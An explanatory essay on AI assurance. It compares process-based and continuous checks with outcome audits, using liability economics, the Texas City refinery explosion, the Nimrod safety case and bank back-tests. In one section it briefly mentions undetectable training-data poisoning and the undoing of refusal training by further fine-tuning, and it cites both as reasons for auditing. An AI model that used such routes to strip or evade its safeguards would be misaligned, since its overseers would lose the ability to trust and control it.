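# Checking AI Systems Before Harm Occurs: Process-Based and Continuous Assurance Compared With Outcome Audits

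## What it means to check before harm and after it

AI assurance means using evidence and argument to give others, such as customers, regulators or the public, justified confidence that an AI system meets stated requirements. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) describes it as measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy a system is. An audit is a systematic examination of a system or organisation against stated criteria, done by someone who neither built it nor runs it. Audits supply some of the evidence for assurance.

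People can judge an AI system by the harm it has already caused, or they can judge it before harm appears by examining how its makers built, tested and supervised it. Accountants faced the same choice. Mökander (2023) recounts in *Auditing of AI* that a British Act of 1844 required company directors to give investors audited accounts, and that auditors at first checked past transactions against fixed rules. In the 1980s they began to examine company processes that could lead to losses later.

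### Three separate distinctions

Discussions of early and late checks tend to run together three distinctions: before or after harm, process or outcome, and once or continuously.

A check is ex ante if it happens before the harm in question could occur, usually before release. It is ex post if it happens after use has produced results or harm. A conformity assessment, which shows whether a product meets its requirements before it goes on the market, is ex ante. An Australian mayor considered an ex post remedy, suing OpenAI, after its chatbot ChatGPT falsely implicated him in a foreign bribery scandal. The case did not go ahead, but Tran (2026) uses it in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* to show how hard it is to decide which country's courts and laws apply. Whether a check is ex ante or ex post depends on the harm in question, because an investigation that comes after one accident may come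 before the next.

An outcome audit judges a system by the recorded results of its use, such as crashes, losses or unequal selection rates. Mökander cites a 2018 study in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that AI systems for classifying people by gender were significantly more accurate for lighter-skinned men than for darker-skinned women. They needed only the systems' answers to show this. Process assurance examines how people design, test, change and supervise a system, and how the organisation makes decisions about safety. BSI (2025), the UK's national standards body, has certified businesses, including KPMG Australia, against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI, but a certified firm can still run a model that performs badly.

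Some checks happen once, and others continue for as long as the system is in use. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, point out that in less than a year OpenAI moved ChatGPT from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, then to a version that could read images, and then connected it to an image generator. A user would have learned little about the later product from a safety check on the original. Continuous assurance renews the evidence as the system changes, so that a conclusion lapses when its assumptions no longer hold.

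A check can combine these features in almost any way:

| Check | Timing | What it examines | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance test before release | Before harm | Outcome | Once |
| Certificate for a company's AI management | Usually before harm | Process | At intervals |
| Review of every model change before it goes live | Before harm | Process | Continuously |
| Inquiry into an accident | After harm | Mostly process | Once |
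| Running count of injuries or complaints | After harm | Outcome | Continuously |

A performance test before release measures outcomes, but it is not an outcome audit because nobody has used the system yet. Accident investigators work after harm has occurred, but they still have to examine process. This is because, according to Mökander, who draws on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, most accidents with engineered systems stem from flawed requirements or handling errors, and few from failed technical components.

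Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) combine these distinctions in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*. They use "audit" for a check on outcomes, mostly after deployment, and "assurance" for work on both outcomes and processes throughout a system's life. They acknowledge that other researchers call this broader work "auditing". Their definitions suit their purpose but leave no easy name for some common situations, such as when a company tests outcomes thoroughly before release and never checks the system again.

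### Early warnings and safety cases

Outcome audits depend on lagging indicators, which count harm already done. Leading indicators measure weakened safeguards or near misses and can warn people before harm occurs. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not.

Suppose a pharmacy chain puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about orders and opening hours, and adds a filter to block any advice on doses. The number of customers who fall ill after following the chatbot's advice is a lagging indicator. Each blocked answer is a near miss, and the weekly number of blocked answers is a leading indicator. The share of software updates that go live before staff have finished testing them is another leading indicator.

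Leading indicators are easy to misread. If the number of blocked answers doubles, the chatbot may have got worse, or the filter may have got better at catching bad answers it used to miss. A low number can also mislead. Manheim and colleagues argue that auditors should expect a responsible company to show them failures that its own monitoring caught, and should treat a lack of such reports as a red flag.

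Test results and indicators need an explanation of why they show that a system is safe enough. Engineers give this explanation in a safety case, a structured argument that connects the evidence to the claim that the system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting.

The pharmacy might claim that fewer than one in 20,000 questions about medicines on its website will lead to dosing advice reaching a customer. Its evidence comes from two tests. In one, the chatbot gave dosing advice in answer to one question in 1,000. In the other, staff wrote examples of dosing advice themselves, and the filter missed one in 50. The company argues that advice reaches a customer only if the chatbot and the filter both fail, so it multiplies the two rates and gets one in 50,000, well below the rate it claims.

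The multiplication is valid only if the filter catches the chatbot's real advice at the same rate as the examples the staff wrote. If the chatbot phrases its advice in unusual ways and the filter misses half of it, the true rate is one in 2,000 and the claim is false, although both test results were correct. Much of an outside reviewer's work is finding assumptions like this one. The figure of one in 1,000 also applies only to the model that was tested. When the chatbot's supplier replaces that model, under continuous assurance the company cannot rely on the claim until staff have repeated the test.

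### Why evidence of harm arrives late

Detection delay is the time from when a hazard enters use to when someone recognises it. It has several parts, which can overlap.

Harm can take time to appear. A person who follows a chatbot's bad tax advice may not learn of the mistake until the tax office writes a year later. Someone then has to report the harm, and many people never do. Susan Rose-Ackerman's *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* cites research that only one in ten injuries caused by medical malpractice results in a lawsuit. Complaints and incident forms demand less effort than lawsuits, but they also miss cases.

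Next, someone has to trace the harm to the system. In *Liability for Accidents*, the economist Steven Shavell (2005) gives the example of people who unknowingly breathe in an odourless, invisible carcinogen. Similarly, a rejected job applicant may not know that software made the decision. Tracing is harder still when several firms helped build the product. Tran describes a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an open model from a US developer such as Meta. If the chatbot gives out false health information, either firm may be at fault.

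Finally, the harm has to stand out from chance variation. Suppose a company receives 100 reports of an error a day for unrelated reasons, and a new fault adds ten. Chance alone moves the daily count by about ten, so one day's count can't establish that there is a fault. Over nine days the fault adds 90 reports, while chance variation in the total is only about 30, so an analyst would have good reason to investigate. If only one affected person in ten sent a report, the analyst would receive 11 reports a day instead of the usual ten, and would need 90 days to reach the same confidence.

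The cost of the delay depends on how many people use the system in the meantime. Take a system that fails seriously once in a million uses and has 10 million uses a day. It produces ten serious failures a day. If the company needs 60 days to recognise the fault and another 10 to fix it, the total is about 700:

failures ≈ failure rate × uses per day × (days to recognise + days to fix)

= 1/1,000,000 × 10,000,000 × (60 + 10) = 700

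Halving the time to recognise the fault would prevent 300 of those failures, and halving the repair time would prevent 50. The same fault in a system with 10,000 uses a day would cause about one failure every 100 days. That is one reason to release a product to a small group first, although the company will learn about the fault more slowly with so few failures.

A test before release might still have missed the fault. If the failure rate is one in a million, 10,000 trial runs have about a one per cent chance of producing the failure at least once. Finding the fault sooner would require other evidence, such as near misses or a weakness in how the company tests and approves changes.

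### The case against waiting for proof

Manheim, Martin and colleagues made the best-known part of their argument in a 2024 preprint, and *AI & Society* published the revised version in 2025. One of their examples is spear-phishing, in which criminals send fraudulent messages tailored to each victim. Language models make such messages cheaper to write. They argue that if evaluators wait for proof that criminals are doing this on a mass scale before testing for it, the evaluation becomes "reactive and ultimately ineffective". They extend this reasoning to threats that do not yet exist, such as some forms of AI-enabled bioterrorism. They judged these implausible when they wrote, but thought that safeguards would already need to be in place by the time anyone could show such uses were possible.

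They also argue that auditors must examine the process as well as the product. An attacker can tamper with training data in ways that leave no visible trace in the finished model, so an auditor who inspects only the model will miss the attack. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but other people can undo this with further training, so auditors have reason to examine versions without the safety training too. Manheim and colleagues compare AI with medicines and nuclear power, whose safety nobody can judge from the final product alone. The audit they want would start with the company's governance and safety commitments, follow data collection and training, and continue with monitoring after release.

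They want auditors to report failures even when the company has already fixed them. Otherwise a company can bring an unsafe system to the audit, let the auditors find the problems, quietly patch each one and get a clean result. The public would learn nothing about how the company came to build an unsafe system.

The argument that waiting makes evaluation reactive is hard to dispute, because it follows from the definition of detection delay. It is less certain that process audits would do better, since that claim rests largely on analogy with other industries. Kim and colleagues, who favour process checks, acknowledge that their framework does not try to establish that a better process causes better outcomes. They rely on this as a widely accepted premise, and say that proving it rigorously would need long-term studies across many fields.

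### The case for remedies after harm

One of Manheim and colleagues' own examples weakens the case for process-based checks. In early 2023, a program called AutoGPT linked several instances of a language model together to carry out multi-step plans. People had assumed that models that only produce text could not do this, and no internal audit of the underlying model had foreseen or tested for the risk. A careful process might not have helped, because the danger came from something outsiders later built on top of the product.

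Tran makes a general argument from this kind of limit. AI systems adapt, draw on changing data and behave differently in different settings, so some harms appear only in real use, and no list of risks drawn up in advance will reliably include them. Often nobody can say how likely or how severe those harms are, a condition economists call Knightian uncertainty. Yet researchers and lawmakers have put most of their effort into prevention. Tran wants more work on who is responsible when an AI system hurts someone, what fair compensation would be, and whether victims can get it within a reasonable time.

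Checks after harm have other advantages. They start from what happened to people, so they can catch failures that nobody foresaw. They are also harder to satisfy on paper. A company can write an excellent safety policy and ignore it, but it can't as easily explain away a well-kept record of injuries. Mökander notes that safety audits can turn into box-ticking, which wastes resources and creates a false sense of security that can make accidents more likely. Compensation matters too, because even excellent prevention does nothing for the people it fails to protect.

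How well a remedy works depends on the speed and spread of the harm. Tran sorts risks by their complexity and by the time available for a response. Private insurance can work where victims are easy to identify and losses easy to measure, and major insurers are already testing policies for losses from chatbot errors. An AI system that escalates a military conflict could do its damage so fast that recognizing it quickly would help little. Cultural or environmental damage may build up over so many years that no single event prompts anyone to act. Remedies after harm suit cases between these extremes, where failures are limited in size and a lesson from one can prevent the next.

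Tran does not propose abandoning prevention, and Manheim and colleagues want monitoring to continue after release. They disagree mainly about where additional effort should go. The economics of accidents offers a more exact way to decide where to direct it.

### Shavell's four factors

Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) compares two ways to control dangerous activities. Under liability, victims sue after harm and the injurer pays. Under regulation, the state sets safety rules in advance. Shavell's *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (2012) notes that officials ordinarily check compliance with such rules whether or not anyone has been harmed. Lawfare, a legal affairs publication, describes regulation of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time) that might include safety standards, inspections,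 and licences to develop or deploy especially risky systems. It adds that such proposals are controversial.

Liability is imposed after harm, but the prospect of it affects what companies do beforehand. In the standard model, which Shavell sets out in his 2005 survey, a company spends *x* on care, the probability of an accident is *p(x)*, which falls as *x* rises, and an accident causes harm *h*. The best level of care for society minimizes *x + p(x)h*, the cost of care plus the expected harm. Under strict liability the company pays for all the harm it causes, so its own expected cost is the same sum, and it chooses that level of care. Suppose a safety test costs $2,000 and cuts the chance of a $1 million accident from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The test saves $5,000 in expected damages, so a company that expects to pay in full will run it.

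Courts more often apply the negligence rule, under which the injurer pays only if it took less care than the court thinks it should have. In a negligence case, the court therefore examines process after harm, while strict liability depends on the outcome alone.

In this simple model liability works perfectly. Shavell's four factors describe how far real conditions depart from it, and whether regulation would do better.

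Liability has an advantage over regulation where companies understand their risks better than officials do. A regulator who sets a safety rule needs to know what precautions cost and how well they work, and will set bad rules if badly informed, while a court that applies strict liability needs to know only how much harm occurred. Regulation has the advantage where officials know more than companies.

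AI developers usually know far more about their systems than any government does. This seems to favour liability, but Ramakrishnan argues in the *Yale Journal on Regulation* that society depends on frontier AI developers to discover new and poorly understood risks, and that the threat of lawsuits can be expected to discourage them from investigating those risks and disclosing what they find. Shavell's earlier survey listed how liability affects the investigation of risks among the questions economists still needed to study. One response is to require developers to disclose information. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the European Union's AI Act requires serious incidents to be reported partly to narrow the gap in knowledge between authorities and frontier AI companies.

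Regulation has an advantage when a company cannot pay for the harm it causes. If the company in the example has assets of only $100,000, that is the most it can lose. Halving the chance of an accident then saves it only $500, so it will not spend $2,000 on the test, even though the test is still worth $5,000 to society. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on frontier AI, points out that the problem affects large firms as well as individuals, and that studies of environmental liability have found strong evidence of it. *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, an essay in the magazine Noema, considers an AI system that kills a million people. Damages would bankrupt the company and exhaust any plausible insurance policy, so the threat of having to pay them would encourage much less care than the size of the harm would justify.

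The chance that injurers will escape suit is another reason to favour regulation. Injurers escape when victims cannot identify the source of the harm, or when a lawsuit would cost more than it could win, and largely the same factors lengthen detection delay. Shavell's survey describes a partial remedy, in which courts multiply damages by 1/*q*, where *q* is the probability that an injurer has to pay. A company that pays in one case out of ten would then pay ten times the harm when a victim wins. This remedy is limited because damages ten times as large are more likely to exceed what the company owns.

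Liability is generally cheaper to administer than regulation. Regulators must write rules and inspect everyone, including companies that will never cause harm, whereas courts become involved only after harm occurs. The saving is greatest when accidents are rare, but it disappears when an activity causes small harms to very large numbers of people, because separate lawsuits would cost more than a single rule. Rose-Ackerman similarly recommends statutes for diffuse harms, for harms without a single identifiable source and for companies too poor to pay damages, and lawsuits for very unlikely events.

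The factors support different approaches for different uses of AI. When a shop's chatbot quotes a customer the wrong price, the customer knows who is responsible and the shop can afford to pay, so there is little reason for the state to approve the chatbot in advance. The case for checks before release is much stronger when victims are unlikely to learn what harmed them, or when a failure could cost more than the developer owns. The rarity of such a costly failure is a weak reason to rely on lawsuits instead.

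Most activities will need both regulation and liability. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), Shavell showed that using them together is generally better than using either alone, because regulators lack knowledge and some injurers escape suit or cannot pay. Rose-Ackerman describes how the law can combine them. A statute can set a minimum that every company must meet, and victims can still argue in court that the company should have done more in their case. She warns that the two will work against each other if an agency has already weighed costs against benefits to set its standard and the courts then demand a higher one.

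## Safety engineering: the Texas City refinery and the Nimrod aircraft

Oil refineries and military aircraft can kill many people in a single accident, so engineers in both fields have long looked for danger in advance. Two accidents less than two years apart show two different ways such checks can fail. Managers at BP's refinery in Texas City trusted a low injury count while the plant decayed. The UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) had an incorrect safety case for its Nimrod patrol aircraft.

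### The explosion at Texas City

On the morning of 23 March 2005, workers at Texas City, the third-largest refinery in the United States, restarted a distillation tower after maintenance. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), they pumped flammable liquid into the tower for more than three hours without drawing any off, contrary to the startup instructions. By 1.04 p.m. the liquid in the 170-foot tower was 158 feet deep, but the control system showed 7.9 feet. The operator's screen showed how much product was leaving the unit but not how much liquid was going in.

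The tower overflowed through a pipe at the top, and the pressure opened three relief valves for six minutes. The liquid ran into a blowdown drum, a vessel meant to catch such releases, and shot out of the drum's stack. The drum dated from the 1950s and had never been connected to a flare, which would have burned off the vapour safely. An idling pickup truck probably ignited the cloud. The explosion killed 15 contractors and injured another 180 people. Those killed were in and around temporary trailers, some of which BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the drum.

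The trade magazine EHS Today reported in *BP* (2005) that BP's own investigators stressed human error, concluding that staff had failed to follow established procedures. The Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, considered this explanation incomplete and found deficiencies at every level of the company. If a company only retrains the operator who overfilled a tower, the instruments that misled the operator remain in place.

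### A good injury record

At the Board's urging, BP's directors set up an outside review of the company's US refineries, according to a US Department of Energy safety advisory (2007). James Baker, a former US secretary of state, led the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel.

The Panel distinguished personal safety from process safety. Personal safety covers accidents that mostly injure one worker at a time, such as slips and falls, while process safety covers fires, explosions and chemical releases. BP had worked hard on personal safety, and its injury rates had improved. In a passage that Izundu quoted in the *Oil & Gas Journal*, the Panel concluded that BP had wrongly taken this improvement as a sign that its process safety was also acceptable.

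The mistake is easy to make. Suppose a refinery records 40 injuries a year, nearly all from falls and strains, and has a one in 30 chance each year of a major explosion. Managers install better handrails, which cuts injuries to 30, but they also postpone maintenance, which raises the yearly chance of an explosion to one in ten. Injuries have fallen by 25 per cent even though the risk of an explosion has tripled. The chance of three years without an explosion is still 73 per cent, so the managers will probably see nothing to change their minds.

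The safeguards at Texas City were deteriorating in much this way. The Board traced the decline to cost-cutting in the 1990s by Amoco, which owned the refinery until it merged with BP in 1999, and then by BP. BP aimed to cut the budget by 25 per cent in 1999 and by another 25 per cent in 2005, although much of the equipment was in disrepair. It also reduced training and staffing. The Board found that too few operators were on duty for the startup, and that fatigue had impaired their performance. Investigators found corrosion and a hole in the float of the high-level alarm on the blowdown drum.

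The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator of workplace safety, also relied on injury rates, concentrating its inspections nationally on sites where they were high. Its inspectors had visited Texas City several times, mostly after deaths, without recognising how likely a catastrophe was. After the explosion they found 301 violations that OSHA classed as both wilful and egregious, and BP paid a fine of $21 million, then the largest in the agency's history. Few OSHA inspectors had the training to examine a refinery's process safety.

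Yet the Board counted 23 deaths at Texas City in the 30 years before the explosion, about one every 16 months, as well as many releases of hazardous material. An outcome audit that included these deaths and releases would have shown a much worse safety record than the injury rate did, so BP erred partly in its choice of lagging indicator.

### The warnings on record

Managers also had more direct evidence. The Board's report documents warnings that go back more than a decade:

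| Date | Warning |
|---|---|
| 1991 | Amoco considered a strategy for replacing blowdown drums with flares |
| 1992 | OSHA issued a citation over a blowdown drum |
| 2002 | A study warned of an impending major incident at the site |
| 2002 | Two further projects offered chances to remove the blowdown drum |
| 2003 | An assessment identified gaps in maintenance |
| 2003 | An internal audit described the condition of infrastructure and assets as poor |
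| 2004 | A review of audits across BP found "systemic underlying issues" |
| 2004 | Process safety performance declined further |
| 2005 | A list of key risks for the year included "Texas City kills someone" |

Most of these warnings came from people examining the refinery's process, and some came years before the explosion. This is good evidence that process assurance can find danger early. But the case also suggests that finding danger may achieve little, since the company was still cutting the budget in 2005 even though people had recognised the danger by 2002 at the latest.

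The list looks more decisive in hindsight than it may have seemed at the time. Investigators already knew that the refinery had exploded when they searched its files for warnings. Other refineries may have had equally worrying audits without exploding. But an audit that reports equipment in poor condition justifies repairs even if no explosion would have followed.

### Four tiers of indicators

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) addressed recommendations to OSHA, the oil industry, BP and the refinery workers' union. One asked the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, and the United Steelworkers to develop standard indicators of process safety. In 2010 the Institute published Recommended Practice 754, which sorts indicators into four tiers:

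| Tier | What a site counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with the most serious consequences | Leaking vapour explodes and kills a worker |
| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences | A small leak burns a worker, who needs treatment but misses no work |
| 3 | Demands on safety systems and breaches of safe limits | A tower fills beyond its limit, and a relief valve sends the excess safely to a flare |
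| 4 | How well people operate and manage the site | A tenth of the inspections of critical alarms are overdue |

The top tiers are lagging indicators, and the lower ones are increasingly leading. A manager at Texas City using this scheme would have looked at overdue repairs and earlier overfilled towers as well as falls. Every tier also relates to the same kind of accident. An untested alarm can allow a tower to overfill, and an overfilled tower can release its contents. Falls on staircases have few such connections to explosions.

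The lower tiers are useful as warnings only if they predict the upper ones, which is hard to test because Tier 1 events are rare. Suppose a company has ten refineries. Five have good lower-tier results and each has a Tier 1 event once every four years on average. The other five have poor results and have events twice as often. Over four years, the company should expect five events in the good group and ten in the poor one. Chance alone would typically move the difference by about four, so a gap of five would prove little. After 16 years, the expected totals would be 20 and 40, with a chance variation of about eight. The pattern would then be fairly clear, but the company would have replaced many of its managers and much of its equipment.

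Combining figures from many companies would give an answer sooner, but only if the companies all measured the same things. Recommended Practice 754 defines Tiers 1 and 2 uniformly so that companies can publish comparable figures. It leaves sites more freedom in the lower tiers, which they use mainly for their own management. This suits site managers, who know which alarms matter most, but makes comparison harder for researchers.

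Indicators also depend on honest reporting, and the Board had criticised the lack of a reporting culture at Texas City. If managers reward a site for having few Tier 3 events, its operators have a reason not to record them. Better indicators also do not guarantee that refineries will learn from old accidents. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Investigation Digest* (2025), published for the twentieth anniversary of the Texas City explosion, connected it to a later fatal release and fire at the BP-Husky refinery in Toledo, Ohio.

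### The loss of Nimrod XV230

The Texas City accident seems to show a need for more scrutiny of processes before harm occurs. The RAF's Nimrod fleet had recently undergone such scrutiny when Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, after refuelling in the air. The aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the causes for the government and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

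He concluded that the most likely source of the fire was fuel that overflowed from a tank during refuelling. The fuel could run back along the outside of the fuselage and seep into a bay that held a duct carrying very hot air. The crew could not reach the bay, which had no fire suppression system. The danger had built up through three design decisions. The aircraft's makers installed the hot-air duct in about 1969, extended the system in about 1979 to supply extra air conditioning, and added permanent in-flight refuelling equipment in about 1989.

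On this account, every part may have worked as designed. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* puts the chance that nothing failed at 50% or more, and calls this perhaps the most damning feature of the accident. An auditor who counted broken components could have missed the danger. If the hazard was fully in place by 1989, it had been present for about 17 years when the aircraft exploded.

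### How the safety case was produced

In September 2002 the MOD made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft, to find hazards of this kind before they caused an accident. According to the Review's executive summary, the Nimrod safety case was prepared between 2001 and 2005. BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer, carried out the first two phases. The MOD's own Nimrod project team carried out the third, and the defence technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser.

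When BAE Systems handed over its work in 2004, it had left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the risk of a fire from the hot-air duct, was in both groups. BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained.

The project team had put a relatively junior person in charge and signed off the work without reading the reports carefully. QinetiQ's representatives also approved it, without reading any of them. Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The project team then went through the outstanding hazards itself and classed H73 as "Tolerable".

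The Military Aviation Authority's manual sets out several of the false claims in the finished case:

| Claim in the safety case | What was true |
|---|---|
| Fire detection and suppression systems protected the area | It had neither |
| The hot-air duct was in use only when the engines started | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight |
| Insulation kept the surface of the ducts cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was missing in places and was in poor condition in others |
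| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked 30 times a year in 1988, and operational aircraft had a leak every fortnight by 2006 |

Anyone who flew or repaired the aircraft could have corrected most of these claims. But very few people at RAF Kinloss, the fleet's base, knew that the safety case existed, and the only computer with full access to it was at a BAE Systems site in Chadderton. The leak records were outcome data, and a reviewer could have compared them with the claimed rate and shown that part of the argument was wrong before anyone was hurt.

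The method found the hazard, which was on the list as H73. Haddon-Cave judged that people working with proper skill and care would have dealt with it and prevented the accident. This judgement is counterfactual but plausible, since the hazard had already been written down and the remaining task was to assess it.

### Why nobody challenged it

The people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and they thought they were documenting something they already knew. A good record had again created false confidence, this time in people whose job was to look for hazards before harm occurred.

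Thirty years without a catastrophic fire is limited evidence of safety, because such fires are rare. Suppose a fleet flies 10,000 hours a year for 30 years, and the chance of a catastrophic fire is one in 300,000 for each hour. The fleet has a 37 per cent chance of completing those 30 years without one. The Nimrod's record was weaker still as evidence, because the earlier flights took place under different conditions. The permanent refuelling equipment dated only from about 1989, the aircraft were getting older, and the RAF had begun to use them heavily over Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq.

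In 1998 a team reviewing the fleet's airworthiness also described low staffing and declining experience, and warned that the RAF was trying to fly as much as before with fewer people and fewer working aircraft. According to the Review's chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, officials dismissed the report as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". In November 2004, while work on the safety case was still under way, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, a near miss that Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake up call".

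The project team was under pressure to save money. The MOD's logistics organisation had a target of cutting its costs by 20 per cent in about five years, and one reorganisation followed another. The MOD had abolished the post of RAF chief engineer and stopped carrying out full airworthiness audits. The leader of the Nimrod team told the Review that he felt "abandoned" after a tier of senior supervision disappeared. Haddon-Cave thought these pressures partly explained the failures of individuals but did not excuse them.

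### Ritual and confirmation bias

The accounting scholar Michael Power had described a more general version of the problem in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditors can rarely inspect everything an organisation does, so they tend to examine its system of controls, checking whether it has procedures and complete records. Organisations then learn to produce what auditors can check. An audit can become a ritual that reassures people but reveals little about the work.

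Haddon-Cave quotes evidence from the public inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash that closely fits this description. Major Holden, a former railway inspector, told the inquiry that auditors "tended to chase paper trails" and seldom looked at what happened on the ground. They checked whether a railway company was following its safety case, but rarely asked whether the safety case was any good. In *Normalisation of Deviance*, Pennington compares the Nimrod with a butcher's business where inspectors failed to notice that the written hygiene plan was untrue.

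Power's argument does not show that every audit of process is a ritual. Auditors at Texas City told BP that its equipment was in poor condition. Their finding was useful because it concerned the refinery itself as well as the paperwork.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer who served on the Baker Panel, is probably the best-known critic of safety cases, according to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025). In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argues that they invite confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to discount the rest. Someone asked to argue that an aircraft is safe will collect reasons to think so. Leveson would rather have engineers look for ways the system could be unsafe.

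An engineer who wants to support a claim that fuel leaks are improbable can cite a standard failure rate and stop there, while one who wants to refute it will ask the mechanics how often they mop up fuel. Haddon-Cave similarly called military safety cases self-fulfilling prophecies.

Defenders of the method can reply that a hazard analysis is open to the same bias if the people doing it believe the aircraft is safe. They can also point out that the Nimrod case broke the method's own rules. The second reply is only partly convincing, because if busy people under financial pressure often use a method badly, that counts against the method even if its rules are sound.

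Better evidence would help settle the argument. *Safety Cases*, a paper by researchers who work on the method, warns of a crisis of legitimacy if the field cannot show that safety cases do what their users need. It calls for studies of how safety cases are supposed to produce their benefits and whether they do. Sujan and colleagues (2016) reviewed the use of safety cases in six UK industries and recommended a more modest role for them in healthcare. They thought hospitals might best use safety cases to set out their risks, and that regulators should be wary of treating them as proof that a service is safe enough. The question now matters beyond aircraft because developers have begun to write safety cases for driverless vehicles and AI models.

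### Risk cases

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he called invaluable when used properly, but he proposed changes that answer many of the criticisms. He wanted the MOD to rename them "risk cases", to make clear that their purpose was to manage risk, not to assume safety. He would define a risk case as "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP" (as low as reasonably practicable). The writer would no longer have to argue that the aircraft is safe, which partly meets Leveson's objection.

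He also wanted risk cases to be short, easy to understand and in proportion to the danger. Consultants had been producing long documents that gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, partly to justify their bills. Under his proposals, the armed forces and their regulator would write the cases themselves, with a major role for the people who fly and repair the aircraft. Staff would keep a single risk case for each aircraft type and update it throughout the type's life.

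Bringing the work in-house is risky because the people who know an aircraft best may also be the most convinced that it is safe, as the Nimrod teams were. Haddon-Cave therefore recommended an independent airworthiness authority as well. He also endorsed a warning from Tim Kelly, a safety-case researcher at the University of York, that organisations train people to write safety cases but often lack people with the skill to challenge them. QinetiQ was a separate company with the title of independent adviser, but this made no difference because its staff did not read the reports.

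The government accepted the need for a new regulator, and in December 2009 the defence secretary, Bob Ainsworth, told the House of Commons about plans for a military aviation authority and for changes in the MOD's relationship with industry (UK Parliament, *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement*, 2009). The Military Aviation Authority now requires the people accountable for the risks of flying an aircraft to show in a safety case how they manage those risks. Its manual has a chapter on the failings of the Nimrod safety case, and the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation includes them in its guidance for nuclear inspectors.

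Parts of the manual in effect require continuous assurance. Reviewers of an aircraft in service must ask whether crews are using it as the safety case describes, and whether incident reports support or contradict the case's claims about the aircraft's safeguards. Honest answers to these questions would have exposed the Nimrod case's errors about the hot-air duct and the fuel leaks.

The Authority did not adopt all of Haddon-Cave's recommendations. It kept the name "safety case", and it still defines one as an argument that a system is safe. Its own auditors found that people in military aviation still had a poor understanding of how to develop and use a robust safety case, especially when buying and introducing new aircraft. According to the manual, safety cases were too often just stores of evidence with no argument to connect it. The Authority commissioned outside research into the problem.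 In October 2016, seven years after Haddon-Cave's report, the researchers were still recommending that the Authority clearly define how to develop a safety case based on an argument.

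## Banks: back-tests, stress tests and model validation

Refineries and air forces learn slowly from catastrophic accidents because such accidents are rare. A bank's trading desk makes or loses money every working day, and its accountants record the result. Trading is therefore close to an ideal case for an outcome audit, because results are frequent, records are good and no victims need to come forward. Bank supervisors also rely on stress tests and model validation, which can find weaknesses before any money is lost.

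### Value at risk and the Basel back-test

Value at risk is an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should rarely exceed. If a bank's one-day value at risk at the 99 per cent level is $10 million, the bank expects to lose more than $10 million on one trading day in 100.

Many banks estimate value at risk from past prices. Analysts might take the price changes of the last 500 days, work out what each day's changes would do to the bank's current holdings, and rank the results from worst to best. The fifth-worst result is the cutoff for the worst 1 per cent. If markets were calm throughout those 500 days, the estimate will be low, even if markets are about to become turbulent.

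Regulators let large banks use their own models to help set how much capital they must hold against trading losses. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. Because a lower estimate means a lower requirement, banks have a reason to prefer models that give low figures. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, responded in 1996 with a back-test. Each bank counts the days in the last 250, about a year of trading, on which it lost more than that day's estimate. The count determines a multiplier that supervisors apply to value at risk when they set the bank's capital requirement:

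| Zone | Days above the estimate | Multiplier | Chance for a correct 99% model | Chance for a model that covers only 98% of days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 3.00 | 89.2% | 43.9% |
| Yellow | 5 to 9 | 3.40 to 3.85 | 10.8% | 53.1% |
| Red | 10 or more | 4.00 | 0.03% | 3.0% |

The chances come from the binomial distribution. If *p* is the chance on any one day of a loss above the estimate, and the days are independent, then:

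P(exactly *k* days) = C(250, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(250 − *k*)

C(250, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* days out of 250. For a correct model, *p* is 0.01, and the chances of zero, one, two, three and four days are 0.081, 0.205, 0.257, 0.215 and 0.134. These add up to 0.892, so the model falls outside the green zone by chance about 11 per cent of the time. For a model that covers only 98 per cent of days, *p* is 0.02 and the five chances add up to 0.439, so it stays in the green zone about 44 per cent of the time even though large losses are twice as frequent as it estimates.

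A stricter limit would not solve the problem. If the yellow zone began at three days, the back-test would flag the faulty model 88 per cent of the time, but it would also flag a correct model 46 per cent of the time. Testing over 1,000 trading days would reduce both errors. A limit of 14 would then wrongly flag about 8 per cent of correct models and miss about 10 per cent of faulty ones. But that test would take four years, and by then the bank would probably have changed both its holdings and its model.

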